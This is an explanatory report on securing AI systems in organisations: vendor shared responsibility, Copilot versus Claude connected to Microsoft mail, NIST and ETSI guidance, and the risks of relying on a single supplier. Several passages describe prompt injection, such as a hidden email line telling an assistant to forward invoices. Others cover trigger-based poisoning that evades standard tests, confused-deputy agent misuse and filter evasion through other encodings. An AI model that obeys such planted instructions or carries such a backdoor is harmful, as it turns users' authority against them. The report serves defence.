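# Organisational practices that keep AI systems secure, and the limits of relying on one vendor's platform

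## What has to be kept secure, and who is responsible for it

AI security means protecting AI systems, and whatever they can reach, from attackers and accidents. An AI system consists of a model and the data, software, accounts, tools and people through which an organisation uses it. Most of this is ordinary computing. For example, a staff chatbot with access to company documents relies on a login page, a file store and a supplier's contract as much as on the model, and an attacker will use the easiest way in.

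*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) is equally broad in what it covers for large language models, the text-producing models behind chatbots. It includes the instructions that developers write for the model, the documents it can search, its stored memories, its tools, the monitoring and the human operators. This breadth matters because a malicious sentence that does nothing to an isolated chatbot can do damage once the same model can write to a database.

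### What can go wrong

Data can leak from several parts of an AI system. A model may memorise rare strings from its training text and repeat them. Software that searches company documents for the model may show an employee a document they should not see. Logs and saved conversations hold further copies of the data. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that a fix in one place does not protect the others, so training a model not to memorise will not help if the document search has loose permissions. Staff can also leak data without any attacker being involved, by pasting customer records into a tool their employer never approved (shadow AI).

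Attackers may try to steal an AI model or the credentials used to access systems. They can steal a model by copying its weights, the numbers that training produces. Even if they can only send the model questions, they can train an imitation on its answers. Most companies rent their models, so protecting credentials matters more for them. These credentials include passwords and access tokens, which let one program act in another on a user's behalf without a password. Anyone who steals a working token can usually do what the legitimate program could do.

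Poisoning means tampering with the material a system learns from or is built from. An attacker can train a model to behave normally until a particular trigger appears, so it passes the standard tests. Downloaded components carry a similar risk because a model's files can include code that runs when someone loads them.

Prompt injection is text placed in material an AI system reads that makes it follow an outsider's instructions. An email might contain a line, invisible to the recipient, telling the assistant to forward last month's invoices. Databases once had a comparable weakness, which programmers learned to fix by keeping commands and data strictly apart. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes the usual defences against prompt injection as attempts to impose that separation on language models, which inherently lack it. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, quotes the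 centre's warning that the risk "cannot be fully mitigated with a product or appliance". Organisations therefore can't fully remove the risk by buying security products, whether from one vendor or several.

An AI agent (a system that takes actions, such as running code or sending email) can do damage through its actions as well as its text. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang consider the most dangerous pattern to be the "confused deputy", in which a user gives the agent some authority and the agent then reads text from an attacker that leads it to use that authority for the attacker's purpose. An agent can also misread an honest request and delete the wrong folder.

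Finally, the service can stop. Attackers can flood it with requests or send it into loops that run up the customer's bill, and a supplier can have an outage with no attacker involved.

### Why security decays

A company could get all of this right on launch day and be exposed a year later without having touched anything.

When a supplier replaces a model with a newer version, safety instructions written for the old one no longer work as they did. Even well-meant retraining on a company's own subject matter can weaken a model's refusals, so Hashemi Natanzi and Tang want the same safety tests repeated after every update. This testing is part of change control, the practice of reviewing, testing and recording every change before it takes effect.

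Both employees and connected apps accumulate permissions over time. People who are promoted or switch departments often keep access they no longer need, as TechTarget's *Understand Microsoft Copilot security concerns* notes, and an AI assistant will use that access even if the employee has forgotten about it. Microsoft's *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* (2025) announced that, under the company's default policy, outside apps would need an administrator's approval before reading email or Teams chats. Microsoft (2026) extended the rule to contacts and tasks. Both changes left existing approvals in force, and the same happens when a customer tightens its own policy. An app that an employee let into a mailbox years ago may therefore still be reading it, even if today's policy would refuse it, unless someone has reviewed and revoked the approval.

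When staff leave, the organisation loses their knowledge of why a connection was approved. Meanwhile, attackers learn which filters a system uses and try other alphabets, encodings or languages until something gets through.

Suppliers also change what their products do. Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, offers a connector that lets Claude read a company's Microsoft email and files. Anthropic later added tools that can send mail, delete files, create inbox rules and, since September 2026, post messages in Teams. It blocked some of these tools by default for organisations that already used the connector. On or after 9 December 2026, any of the blocked tools that an administrator has not set will switch to "needs approval", which lets Claude use the tool once the user agrees. There are exceptions, including for organisations that have blocked the whole connector, and the tools still depend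 on matching permissions on Microsoft's side. An administrator who approved the connector when it could only read, and has not changed its settings since, may therefore find that Claude can now send mail.

### Governance, staffing and operations

A company needs three kinds of practice to catch a change like that. Governance determines who makes decisions and who is responsible for the results, including who may let an assistant send email. Staffing means having someone with the time to read the supplier's notice and the skill to understand it. Operations is the daily work, such as changing the setting, checking that the change worked and watching the logs afterwards. A company can fail at any one of these while doing well at the other two.

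CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, gives a fairly concrete picture of the governance part. The people who hold it set the acceptable level of risk, check that controls work, make sure that plans for incidents exist, and keep a register of problems in which each has an owner and a deadline. (Official frameworks cover similar ground.)

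Staffing is easier to neglect because buying a product can look like a substitute for it. But even with a ready-made assistant, Microsoft leaves user training entirely to the customer. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports that developers often delegate security to the model itself, through vaguely worded instructions, or to end users who cannot fully judge the risks.

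### Dividing the work with a supplier

An organisation that runs everything on its own premises is responsible for all of its security. When it rents from a cloud provider, the two divide the duties, an arrangement the industry calls shared responsibility. In Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model*, the split depends on whether the customer rents a finished application (software as a service), a platform on which to build one (platform as a service), or little more than the computers (infrastructure as a service). The more finished the product, the more of the security work the provider does.

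Microsoft divides AI into the platform that runs the model, the application built on it, and how people use the application. It advises customers to start with finished products, such as its own Copilot assistants, because these require the least expertise. Microsoft has a commercial interest in that advice, but it is right that a finished product leaves the customer fewer parts to run.

CoSAI wants exactly one accountable party for each component. In its example, a customer-service chatbot leaks personal data after a prompt injection, and four parties are accountable for different parts of the failure. The model's maker is accountable for the model's susceptibility to the attack and for documenting its known weaknesses. The cloud provider is accountable for the isolation that limits the damage. The application's developer should have stopped the chatbot from reaching the personal data, and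 the company that deployed it should have classified that data, decided what the chatbot could read and kept a response procedure ready. CoSAI does not apply its rule everywhere, since it has the agent platform's provider and the application's developer share accountability for agents that act with little supervision.

These divisions of responsibility do not bind the person harmed. CoSAI cites a Canadian ruling that made an airline pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot contradicted the airline's actual bereavement policy. Responsibility for agents raises the same difficulty. Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) addresses it with an "Agent Owner", who is ultimately accountable for everything the agent does and cannot delegate that accountability.

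Customers also choose how many suppliers to deal with. In an integrated vendor stack, one supplier sells the model, cloud, identity service, data protection and security monitoring, all designed to work together. In an assembled system, the parts come from several suppliers or from the customer's own developers, and the customer connects them.

### One assistant, built two ways

Take a company that wants an assistant to answer questions from its employees' email and files, which it already keeps with Microsoft.

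An organisation could buy Microsoft 365 Copilot. An employee types a question, Copilot retrieves relevant messages and documents, a model drafts an answer from them, and Microsoft filters the answer before displaying it. Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview* describes the company as operating the full application stack. The models come from OpenAI, so although the customer deals with one supplier, that supplier did not make every part.

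Or it could connect Claude to the same mail and files. The employee signs in to Microsoft, whose identity service issues an access token for Anthropic's connector. The connector's server exchanges this for a second token that gives access to the employee's data. Anthropic never receives the password. Access tokens typically last 60 to 90 minutes, but the connector uses a refresh token to get new ones automatically. By default, the refresh token expires only after 90 days without use, so a connection that someone uses every week can stay open until somebody closes it.

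The Microsoft 365 connector for Claude requests delegated permissions, so Claude can open only what the signed-in employee could already open, although Office 365 for IT Pros' *Using the Microsoft 365 Connector for Claude* (2026) acknowledges that the list of permissions looks alarming at first sight. Microsoft places the same limit on Copilot. The limit is only as effective as the company's file permissions. Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* describes a finance analyst who technically had access to a spreadsheet of payroll bonuses but never looked for it, until an assistant brought it up.

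The table sets out who holds each duty, going by what the two suppliers publish and by CoSAI's division of work after a leak.

| Duty | Integrated: Microsoft 365 Copilot | Assembled: Claude with Microsoft mail and files |
|---|---|---|
| Patching the model service | Supplier (Microsoft) | Supplier (Anthropic; Microsoft patches the mail and file services) |
| Setting file permissions | Customer | Customer |
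| Approving connected apps | Customer, for any outside app or data source it adds | Customer, in two places: Claude's settings and Microsoft's |
| Reading the logs | Customer; Microsoft keeps them | Customer; Microsoft and Anthropic each keep some |
| Responding to a leak | Customer, with Microsoft repairing its own service | Customer, with each supplier repairing its own service |

The two columns are surprisingly alike. CoSAI classes both Copilot and Claude as fully managed applications, and in both cases the customer keeps four of the five duties. The assembled version adds work where Claude connects to Microsoft's systems. For instance, many companies allow sign-ins only from their own network. Claude's requests reach Microsoft from Anthropic's servers, so in Anthropic's testing such a rule blocks the connector for every employee, and the customer has to make an exception for Anthropic's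 addresses. Checks on the employee's device are also less effective, because Microsoft evaluates the device the employee used when connecting, which may not be the one in use now. An investigator may also need logs from both companies, since Microsoft's show which files and messages the connector opened, while Anthropic's record sign-ins and tool use.

The integrated version also has gaps. Companies can put sensitivity labels on files to mark them confidential and restrict what anyone may do with them. Copilot's chat does not recognise these labels on data from connected outside sources, and Microsoft says it also does not recognise the labels that protect Teams meetings and chats. The audit log records Copilot's activity but not the text of the question or the answer, which an investigator has to retrieve with a separate search tool. Still, one supplier holds all of these records, and the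 Microsoft tools that search them also cover the company's files.

A company takes on much more responsibility if it builds its own assistant on a rented model. Microsoft makes the company accountable for choosing the model, writing its instructions, configuring its plug-ins and building the application's safety systems, while Microsoft still secures the underlying platform.

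## What official guidance tells organisations to do

Government agencies, standards bodies and research groups have all published advice on securing AI systems, and most of it overlaps. This agreement is good evidence of what informed people believe, but much weaker evidence of what works, because the advice is based on very little data about outcomes.

### The main documents

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, already had a general cybersecurity framework, which lists 106 outcomes for an organisation to aim at. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, went through all 106 and noted what AI changes about each. They also proposed priorities from 1 (most urgent) to 3, with separate rankings for securing AI systems, using AI in defence and resisting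 attackers who use AI. NIST called this a preliminary draft, and NIST planned to follow it with a fuller public draft in 2026. In mid-November 2026 the project's page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments". (The new name follows an executive order of 29 September, which told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".)

A companion project is further behind. NIST keeps a large catalogue of security controls, and an "overlay" selects and adapts the ones that matter for a particular kind of system. NIST first aimed to publish a draft AI overlay in early fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. Instead, NIST (2026) issued an annotated outline in January and moved the draft to the quarter ending in June. NIST updated the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, on 20 October,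 but the page lists no draft after that outline. The outline covers only predictive AI, such as software that screens job applicants or forecasts when a machine will break down. Later volumes will cover chatbots and agents, and NIST expects to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

Europe has a finished standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the standards body ETSI. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces it to the voluntary AI Cyber Security Code of Practice that the British government published in January 2025, and to earlier guidelines from the NCSC and its American counterpart. The standard has 13 principles, each with detailed provisions, and uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It gives duties to developers, who create or adapt a system, to "system operators",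 who deploy it, and to "data custodians", who control the permissions and integrity of the data. One company can hold several of these roles. For example, a company that connects Claude to its email is a system operator and also the data custodian of that email.

Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026) divide the work inside an organisation into 18 steps, from "self-assess" to "improve", in *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They identify the teams most likely to carry out each step, though they try not to prescribe exact roles. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) covers how to divide the work between companies. It lists 243 control objectives and marks which party owns each, such as the cloud provider, the model's maker, the application's provider or the customer.

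The guidance documents order the work differently. ETSI follows a system's life from design to disposal. NIST groups the work by purpose, starting with governance and ending with recovery after an incident. Crichton and colleagues follow the stages of adopting AI, including buying, then testing, then approval.

### What the advice rests on

Megas and colleagues call their ranking of priorities "a subjective exercise" that draws on observations in the field, expert judgement or both. ETSI's bibliography has 25 entries, mostly laws, standards, frameworks and catalogues of attacks. None is a study comparing organisations that followed the advice with organisations that did not.

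CSET's numbers are larger, but they are counts of advice. Crichton and colleagues at CSET condensed 7,741 recommendations from 52 guidance documents into 258, then collected more than 1,200 resources on how to carry them out. A practice that appears in most of the 52 documents has plenty of support among experts, but the documents aren't independent observations, because their writers read and cite one another. ETSI cites NIST, and both cite the OWASP AI Exchange, a community guide to AI security, and ATLAS, the research organisation MITRE's catalogue of attacks. MITRE staff also helped write the NIST draft. ETSI's list includes papers by Google, Amazon and Cisco, which sell security products.

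Expert agreement is still useful. Some practices don't need to be tested in a trial because their effect follows directly from how the technology works. For example, revoking a stolen access token stops it from working. The documents are much less helpful to a company that can afford only half of the practices and wants to know which half would prevent more losses. It would need insurance claims and other records to work that out.

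### Listing the systems and naming an owner

Securing AI systems starts with an inventory, because a company can't patch or switch off a system it doesn't know it has. ETSI requires developers, operators and data custodians to maintain a comprehensive inventory, including the connections between items. For AI used in cyber defence, Megas and colleagues would list models, keys, agents and data, with their integrations and permissions. The same fields suit an office assistant. An entry for the Claude connector would record which Microsoft permissions it holds, which of its tools can send mail or delete files, and who approved them.

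The inventory of AI tools is harder to complete when suppliers add AI features to software the organisation already owns, or when staff bring in their own tools. Megas and colleagues suggest sorting network traffic by whether it comes from people inside the organisation, ordinary automated processes, AI tools or the outside world. Traffic from an AI tool that isn't in the inventory should then stand out, though this won't catch an employee who uses a chatbot on their own phone.

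Organisations should also keep a list of their datasets. Megas and colleagues give this a higher priority than the list of software, because a model's behaviour depends so heavily on its training data. The list should show where each dataset came from, what agreements or consents apply to it and how it has been transformed, since an unexplained modification may be a sign of poisoning.

ETSI and the NIST draft both require organisations to maintain these inventories, but neither sets a date for updating them. The most practical approach is probably to require a new inventory entry before approving any purchase or connection.

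Megas and colleagues also want a human to be responsible for what an AI system does, and the people who manage AI systems to have enough authority and budget for the job. The Cloud Security Alliance's "Agent Owner" is a similar idea. ETSI recommends building in the means for human oversight but does not ask for a named owner. Where a company counts that oversight as a safeguard, ETSI requires technical measures to make it effective. For instance, if a company relies on employees to approve every email that Claude sends, the approval screen has to show them what they are approving.

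Owners and users both need training. ETSI requires organisations to include AI in their security training, tailor that training to people's roles and review it regularly, including when a substantial new threat appears.

### Checking suppliers and planning to leave

Before using an outside component or provider, a company following ETSI's guidance must carry out due diligence that covers risks specific to AI. It may still choose a poorly documented model, but it must justify the choice in writing (for example, because no other supplier existed), add safeguards and share the explanation with its users. Megas and colleagues advise buyers to consider how open a supplier is about its data, training and evaluation methods. A small customer of a large AI company may struggle to get this information.

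The review continues after the contract is signed. Megas and colleagues rank monitoring suppliers during the relationship above the checks made beforehand. They would also include suppliers in incident planning and, for defensive AI tools, write disclosure and incident support into the contract.

The guidance gives much less attention to leaving a supplier. The NIST draft assigns priority 3 to planning for the end of a contract. Its only AI-specific advice on this is to read the terms of service at the start to see who owns the data and what the supplier may do with it. ETSI covers deleting data when a system closes, but not moving the work elsewhere.

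The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It covers technology services in general, including AI. Firms must keep a register of their technology contracts. Before signing a contract for a service that supports a critical or important function, a firm must weigh the alternatives and consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the firm already depends on it for other things. For these services, the firm also needs a documented exit plan, which it must test and review periodically, and a contract that requires the supplier to keep providing the service during a transition period.

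DORA also puts the most important suppliers under direct supervision. In November 2025 the EU's financial supervisory authorities named 19 of them, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. A bank may still buy everything from one supplier, but it must already have a plan for leaving. A plan for dropping the Claude connector might fit on a page, since the mail and files would stay where they are, but a plan for leaving Microsoft would have to cover the mail, the files, the sign-in service and the logs.

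### Limiting what people and agents can reach

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access that its job requires. ETSI requires this wherever an AI system interacts with other systems or data, and calls for a risk assessment of the permissions. Megas and colleagues give it priority 1. They want AI systems to have their own identities and credentials, so that an investigator can tell what each one did. For agents used in defence, they also recommend reviewing permissions periodically, as for any other powerful account. NIST suggests in its January outline that training, live use and monitoring should use separate identities, and expects that the permissions people and programs need will change over a system's life.

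The two office assistants described earlier only partly fit this model, because each can open everything the signed-in employee can, even though a question about last week's meeting might need only three files. Giving the agent a separate account with narrower access would be safer if an attacker stole its credentials or took control of it through an email. It would also be more work, because an administrator would have to decide what the agent needs for each task.

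Megas and colleagues are stricter about agents that can run code. In most applications, they would restrict this ability, confine it to an isolated environment, subject it to approval and monitoring, or remove it.

### Protecting data and model weights

Most of the advice on data is standard security practice, such as encrypting it, backing it up and controlling who can read it. Searching by meaning with AI makes it harder for a company to control what it shares. Megas and colleagues explain that such a search returns whatever seems related to the question, whereas a conventional database query returns the fields a programmer specified. They also treat a model as being as sensitive as the data it was trained on and the data it can access in use. A model trained on payroll records therefore needs the same protection as the payroll, even if it only answers questions about holiday allowances.

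ETSI adds duties for each role. Developers must keep non-public training data inside their training and development environments. Data custodians must ensure that a system's intended use suits the sensitivity of the data. Operators must tell users where and how the system will use and store their data, including whether employees will read it or a model will be retrained on it. ETSI also requires developers, custodians and operators to check and clean data and inputs when they design a model, and again when they revise it in response to user feedback.

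In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Nevo and colleagues (2024) described five levels of security for a model's weights. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Their recommendations include keeping copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and reducing how many people have access to the weights. They thought that reaching level 5 would probably require help from national security agencies.

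Developers have since adopted some of this. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced a security standard aimed mainly at non-state attackers. It requires two people to authorise access to the weights and limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the files are so large, the speed limit gives defenders time to notice a theft. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's levels to specify how well the company should protect models with dangerous capabilities. A company that rents its model can't take these measures itself, but it can ask about them when reviewing the supplier.

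### Logging, testing and responding to incidents

ETSI requires operators to log what the system and its users do. It only recommends that they analyse the logs for breaches, anomalies and unexpected changes in the model's behaviour, so a company could meet the requirement without reading its logs.

Megas and colleagues rate logging as priority 1, partly because ordinary logs omit some AI system settings, such as the threshold at which a detector raises an alarm. They want logs for defensive AI tools to record the request, the response and whether the response complied with policy. Copilot's audit log would not meet that standard by itself because it omits the text of questions and answers.

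Red teaming, the practice of attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses, falls under testing. ETSI requires developers to test a system before releasing it and operators to test it again before deploying it, with the developer's support. It recommends that testers be independent and have relevant skills, and that developers share their findings. Operators need to repeat the testing because the developer cannot know what each customer will connect to the system. A model that resists hidden instructions in the developer's tests may still follow one in a customer's inbox, where it can also send mail. Megas and colleagues suggest coordinating tests with the suppliers of models and data.

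An incident plan for an AI system needs some steps that a plan for ordinary software would lack. Megas and colleagues describe reducing what the model can reach (its data, tools or networks), finding the cause in the logs, and restoring a stable version of the model and possibly its dataset. For defensive AI, they also suggest deciding in advance when to switch off an agent's ability to act alone. If the email assistant starts forwarding invoices to a stranger, the company can disable its mail-sending tool within minutes and leave the rest running while someone reads the logs. But the company would need the supplier's help to restore an earlier model, because only the supplier has a copy.

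ETSI requires developers and operators to create, test and maintain an incident plan and a recovery plan, but lets them decide how often to test them. They must also publish a policy for people who want to report a vulnerability.

When a company retires a system, ETSI requires it to involve the data custodians and securely delete the relevant data and configuration details. For a connected assistant, this should include deleting its permissions. If a company only tells staff to stop using the Claude connector, a refresh token will keep working for about three months. The supplier may also hold saved conversations, and whether the customer can have them deleted depends on the contract it signed at the start.

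### Where the documents differ

The table compares the NIST draft's priorities for securing AI systems with ETSI's wording. Megas and colleagues call priority 3 "foundational" and often assign it to items that ordinary security practice already covers, so a 3 does not mean that an item is unimportant.

| Practice | Priority proposed by Megas and colleagues | ETSI |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 1 for data, 2 for software | Required |
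| Named owner | 3 | Not mentioned; means of human oversight recommended |
| Supplier review | 2 before the contract, 1 during it | Required before use |
| Exit from a supplier | 3 | Not covered |
| Least privilege | 1 | Required |
| Protection of stored data | 1 | Required |
| Change control | 1 for settings, 2 for changes in general | Re-testing and notice to users required |
| Logging | 1 | Logging required, analysis recommended |
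| Security testing | 3 for learning from tests | Required, with independent testers recommended |
| Incident plan | 3 | Required |
| Retirement | 3 for removing software | Secure deletion required |

The documents agree on access, data and logging. They differ most on incident plans and testing, largely because they have different purposes. ETSI sets a minimum for everyone. Megas and colleagues assume that the organisation already has a security programme and identify where AI needs attention soonest. A company without such a programme could misread their ranking and put off writing an incident plan because it is marked 3.

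They also differ on who is accountable. ETSI often assigns a duty to "Developers and System Operators" together, including the duty to have an incident plan, while CoSAI wants one accountable party for each component. Under ETSI's wording, a supplier and its customer could each assume that the other is handling a duty. The Cloud Security Alliance's matrix is more useful here because a customer can go through it line by line with a supplier and find the duties that neither has accepted.

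The documents give little detail on how often to do anything. ETSI gives no interval in days or months for any of its provisions. Megas and colleagues mostly ask for policies, training and risk assessments to be updated more frequently than for other software. NIST's January outline is more concrete about vulnerability scanning, which it calls for at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals the organisation sets according to its risk. Tying scans to events makes sense for systems that change at irregular times, but it only works if somebody notices the events.

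### Following one model update

A company might build its own email assistant on a rented model. The supplier might then announce that it will withdraw the current version in 60 days, and offer a newer one.

The notice has to reach the assistant's owner, who opens a record of the change. Megas and colleagues want version control for any change to hardware, software, settings or training data. The record therefore starts with the assistant's current model version, written instructions, filter thresholds, connected tools and the permissions of those tools. Without this starting point, nobody could later tell whether a fault came from the new model or from an edit to the instructions in the same week.

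Next, the owner works out what the update could affect. NIST's outline, though written for predictive AI, gives a usable list that includes infrastructure, software, the data pipeline, privacy and the model's behaviour. ETSI requires a new threat review whenever a setting or option is added. If the new model can read images and the old one could not, an attacker could now hide instructions in a picture attached to an email. ETSI wants developers to manage the risk from functions a system does not need, so the company should block images if the assistant has no use for them.

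Megas and colleagues warn that it can be impossible to predict what a change to a model will do without making the change and testing the result. The company should make and test changes away from its live mail, and NIST proposes separate test environments as one of its controls. ETSI requires developers and operators to re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use, and this company is both a developer and an operator.

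Suppose the company has 200 test emails containing hidden instructions. The old model obeyed the instructions in 4 of them and the new one obeys them in 11, although it answers ordinary questions better. Its overall accuracy score might well improve, but Megas and colleagues caution that accuracy often fails to capture whether a model performs adequately. None of the documents sets an acceptable number of failures. NIST's outline calls for each organisation to define its own quality measures and for models to meet them before they go into use. It would be wise to set the limit before seeing the results, when nobody yet has a reason to argue for a lenient one.

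The company might respond by rewriting the assistant's instructions or removing its ability to send mail without approval, and then rerun the same tests. Once the results fall within the limit, the owner approves the change and records why. ETSI requires the company to tell users about the update beforehand, in a form they can understand.

After switching models, the company scans for vulnerabilities again and watches the logs for sudden or gradual changes in behaviour. It also updates the inventory and the incident plan to refer to the new model.

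If something goes wrong in the first few weeks, the company can go back to the old model. ETSI recommends being able to restore a known good state, and the company has kept its old instructions and settings, but it never had a copy of the model itself. After the 60 days, it can only restrict the assistant, switch it off or move to another model, which would need the same tests.

The supplier therefore decides how well the customer can control the change. ETSI recommends, but does not require, that developers test a major update as if it were a new model and help operators respond to changes, for example by offering preview access and a choice of versions. A company using a finished product may get no preview or choice of version, and can then test the new model only after its staff have started using it. ETSI would still require that company, as an operator, to warn its users before the change,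 which it can't do if the supplier gives no notice. A customer that wants a preview, a notice period or continued access to the old version has to negotiate for it before signing the contract.

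## The theory of relying on one supplier

Every extra supplier means another contract to negotiate and another connection to maintain, which gives a company reason to buy everything from one. In the early 2000s, people argued about relying on Microsoft Windows, which ran on nearly every office computer, and much of that argument applies to integrated vendor stacks today. One fault may disable several safeguards inside a company, or it may hit thousands of companies at once. These two dangers are easy to confuse, and buying from a single supplier can make a company safer while increasing the risk that thousands fail together.

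### Fewer things to set up wrongly

In 2007 the US Air Force planned to run virtually identical software on all its new desktop computers, and asked a group of experts about the security risks. Fred Schneider and his Cornell colleague Ken Birman wrote up the findings in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008). They divided attacks into three types by what the attacker exploits. A configuration attack exploits a mistake by whoever set up the software. A technology attack exploits a bug the manufacturer left in. A trust attack starts from one compromised machine and exploits the trust that other machines place in it.

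Identical software helps against configuration attacks, because experts can work out one good configuration and lock it on every machine. In a varied network, somebody has almost certainly set up some machine badly. Identical software makes technology attacks worse, since every machine has the same bugs. Birman and Schneider thought that variety, besides making configuration attacks worse, also made trust attacks worse, because an attacker can break into the easiest machine and then move on to the rest. They advised the Air Force to go ahead with identical software, but admitted that this advice depended on configuration errors being a major source of breaches. Nobody had given the workshop the data to check that.

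AI systems have many settings that can be misconfigured, especially where one supplier's product connects to another's, as when Claude connects to Microsoft mail. An integrated stack has fewer of these connections. With one identity system, an administrator can close a departing employee's account once instead of separately in each product. With one log, an investigator doesn't have to match records from different companies. And if the supplier chooses safe defaults, even customers who never review their settings benefit.

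A large supplier can also employ more security staff than almost any customer could, but this helps less than one might expect, as the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson explained in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). Suppose a product has a million bugs, and finding any particular one takes a billion hours of testing on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year should find one bug. A defender who tests for 10 million hours should find about 10,000, but there is only a 1% chance that the attacker's bug is among them. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which doesn't follow from his figures. The corrected numbers strengthen his point.) So customers can expect a big team to configure products well and repair them quickly, but not to find every hole before an attacker does.

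Integration might also solve an incentive problem. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2003) studied firms whose risk depends partly on whether other firms protect themselves. Their main example was airlines, and they considered computer security similar. When the firms are alike, there are often two stable outcomes: everyone invests in protection, or no one does.

An invented example shows how this happens. Two connected companies would each lose £100,000 in a breach. An unprotected company has a 10% chance of a direct breach, and £9,000 of protection removes that chance. An unprotected company also exposes its neighbour to a 20% chance of a breach through the connection, which the neighbour's own protection can't stop. If its neighbour is protected, a company that buys protection saves £10,000 on average, so the purchase is worthwhile. If its neighbour is unprotected, the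 company would lose the £100,000 anyway in 20% of cases, so protection saves only £8,000 on average and isn't worth buying. Someone who owned both companies would protect both, spending £18,000 to save an average of £56,000.

A supplier that makes both products is in that owner's position only if it pays for the breaches, but mostly its customers do. Kunreuther and Heal discuss insurance, liability, outside inspection and regulation as ways to make firms take account of the harm they cause others.

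### Incentives, lock-in and quality that buyers can't see

Anderson expects trouble wherever the party that could protect a system isn't the one that suffers when it fails. His example is fraud at cash machines. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, a customer who disputed a withdrawal had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. The banks grew careless and fraud spread. American banks had to prove the customer wrong, and they suffered much less fraud while spending less on security. A customer can apply Anderson's point to an AI supplier by reading the contract's limits on the supplier's liability.

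Buyers also can't easily judge how secure a product is. Anderson borrows an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which a market has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they offer $2,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, and once buyers notice that only bad cars are left, the price falls to $1,000. Security products have the same problem. For example, a customer can't easily see how well a cloud provider separates one customer's data from another's. Integrated stacks share this weakness with separate products, since a company that buys from five suppliers can't see into their products either.

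However, integration removes one check. The supplier's own tools report on its model and cloud, whereas a separate monitoring company would have no reason to hide the supplier's failures. Anderson was already sceptical of a milder arrangement, the Common Criteria scheme for certifying secure products, in which the vendor pays the laboratory that evaluates its product and can shop around for the one that asks the fewest questions. He had been involved in about half a dozen disputed cases and found the scheme satisfactory in none of them. He also observed that managers knowingly buy inferior products from big-name vendors because this makes them less likely to be fired if something goes wrong, so a stack's popularity is poor evidence that it is secure.

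Lock-in keeps dissatisfied customers from leaving. Anderson cites a result from economics that the value of a supplier's customer base equals the total cost of switching for all those customers. The supplier therefore has a reason to make switching expensive, and security features can help it do so. His example was Passport, a Microsoft service that let people use one login for many websites. To take part, a website originally had to run Microsoft's server software. Microsoft also kept all the users' credit card details, which Anderson called "a huge target". The single identity system that makes an integrated stack easy to manage is thus also the part that attackers most want to break into, and probably the hardest for customers to leave.

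### One fault in thousands of companies

Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, made the best-known case against Microsoft's dominance. They distinguished between redundancy and diversity. A second identical computer protects a company when the first breaks down at random, but not against an attack that works on both. Worms, malicious programs that spread by themselves, had recently infected millions of Windows machines because nearly all of them had the same weaknesses. Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a government or critical industry.

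Geer and colleagues also criticised tight integration itself. Microsoft's programs communicated through complex, undocumented connections that competitors couldn't use. They thought security designers paid less attention to such connections than to those open to outsiders. If they were right, an integrated stack still has connections between its parts that customers can't inspect.

Some of the researchers' evidence was weak. They estimated that Windows had 15 to 35 times as many flaws as its competitors by squaring the amount of code, a rule of thumb, rather than by counting flaws. RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) described the publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, as closely associated with most of Microsoft's major competitors. The association said the researchers had reached their conclusions independently.

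Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, argued that using a popular product carries an extra risk, which it called a "monoculture penalty", because popular products attract more attackers and infections spread faster when most of the machines they reach are vulnerable.

The replies mostly concerned cost. In *Monoculture* (2003), a printed exchange with Geer, Dave Aucsmith pointed out that airlines standardise their aircraft to save on purchasing and maintenance, rather than flying as many types as possible in case one has a design defect. Bruce Schneier, a former co-author of Geer's, came to agree with much of this. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he added that machines running the same software still differ in their settings, firewalls and updates, which helps explain why the Storm worm reached at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. He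 preferred one system set up by experts to two set up by less expert people. He also thought that going from one product to two gained very little, since the diversity that protects potatoes in South America comes from hundreds of varieties. Geer later wrote in ACM Queue that there are advantages both to having all computers alike and to having them all different.

A single supplier can create some diversity without a second product. Windows Vista placed parts of the operating system at different memory addresses on different machines, so an attack written for one machine would probably crash another instead of taking it over. In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) thought that running identical software with this kind of automatic variation was a sensible defence. But this variation wouldn't stop prompt injection, because moving a program around in memory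 doesn't change how a model processes text.

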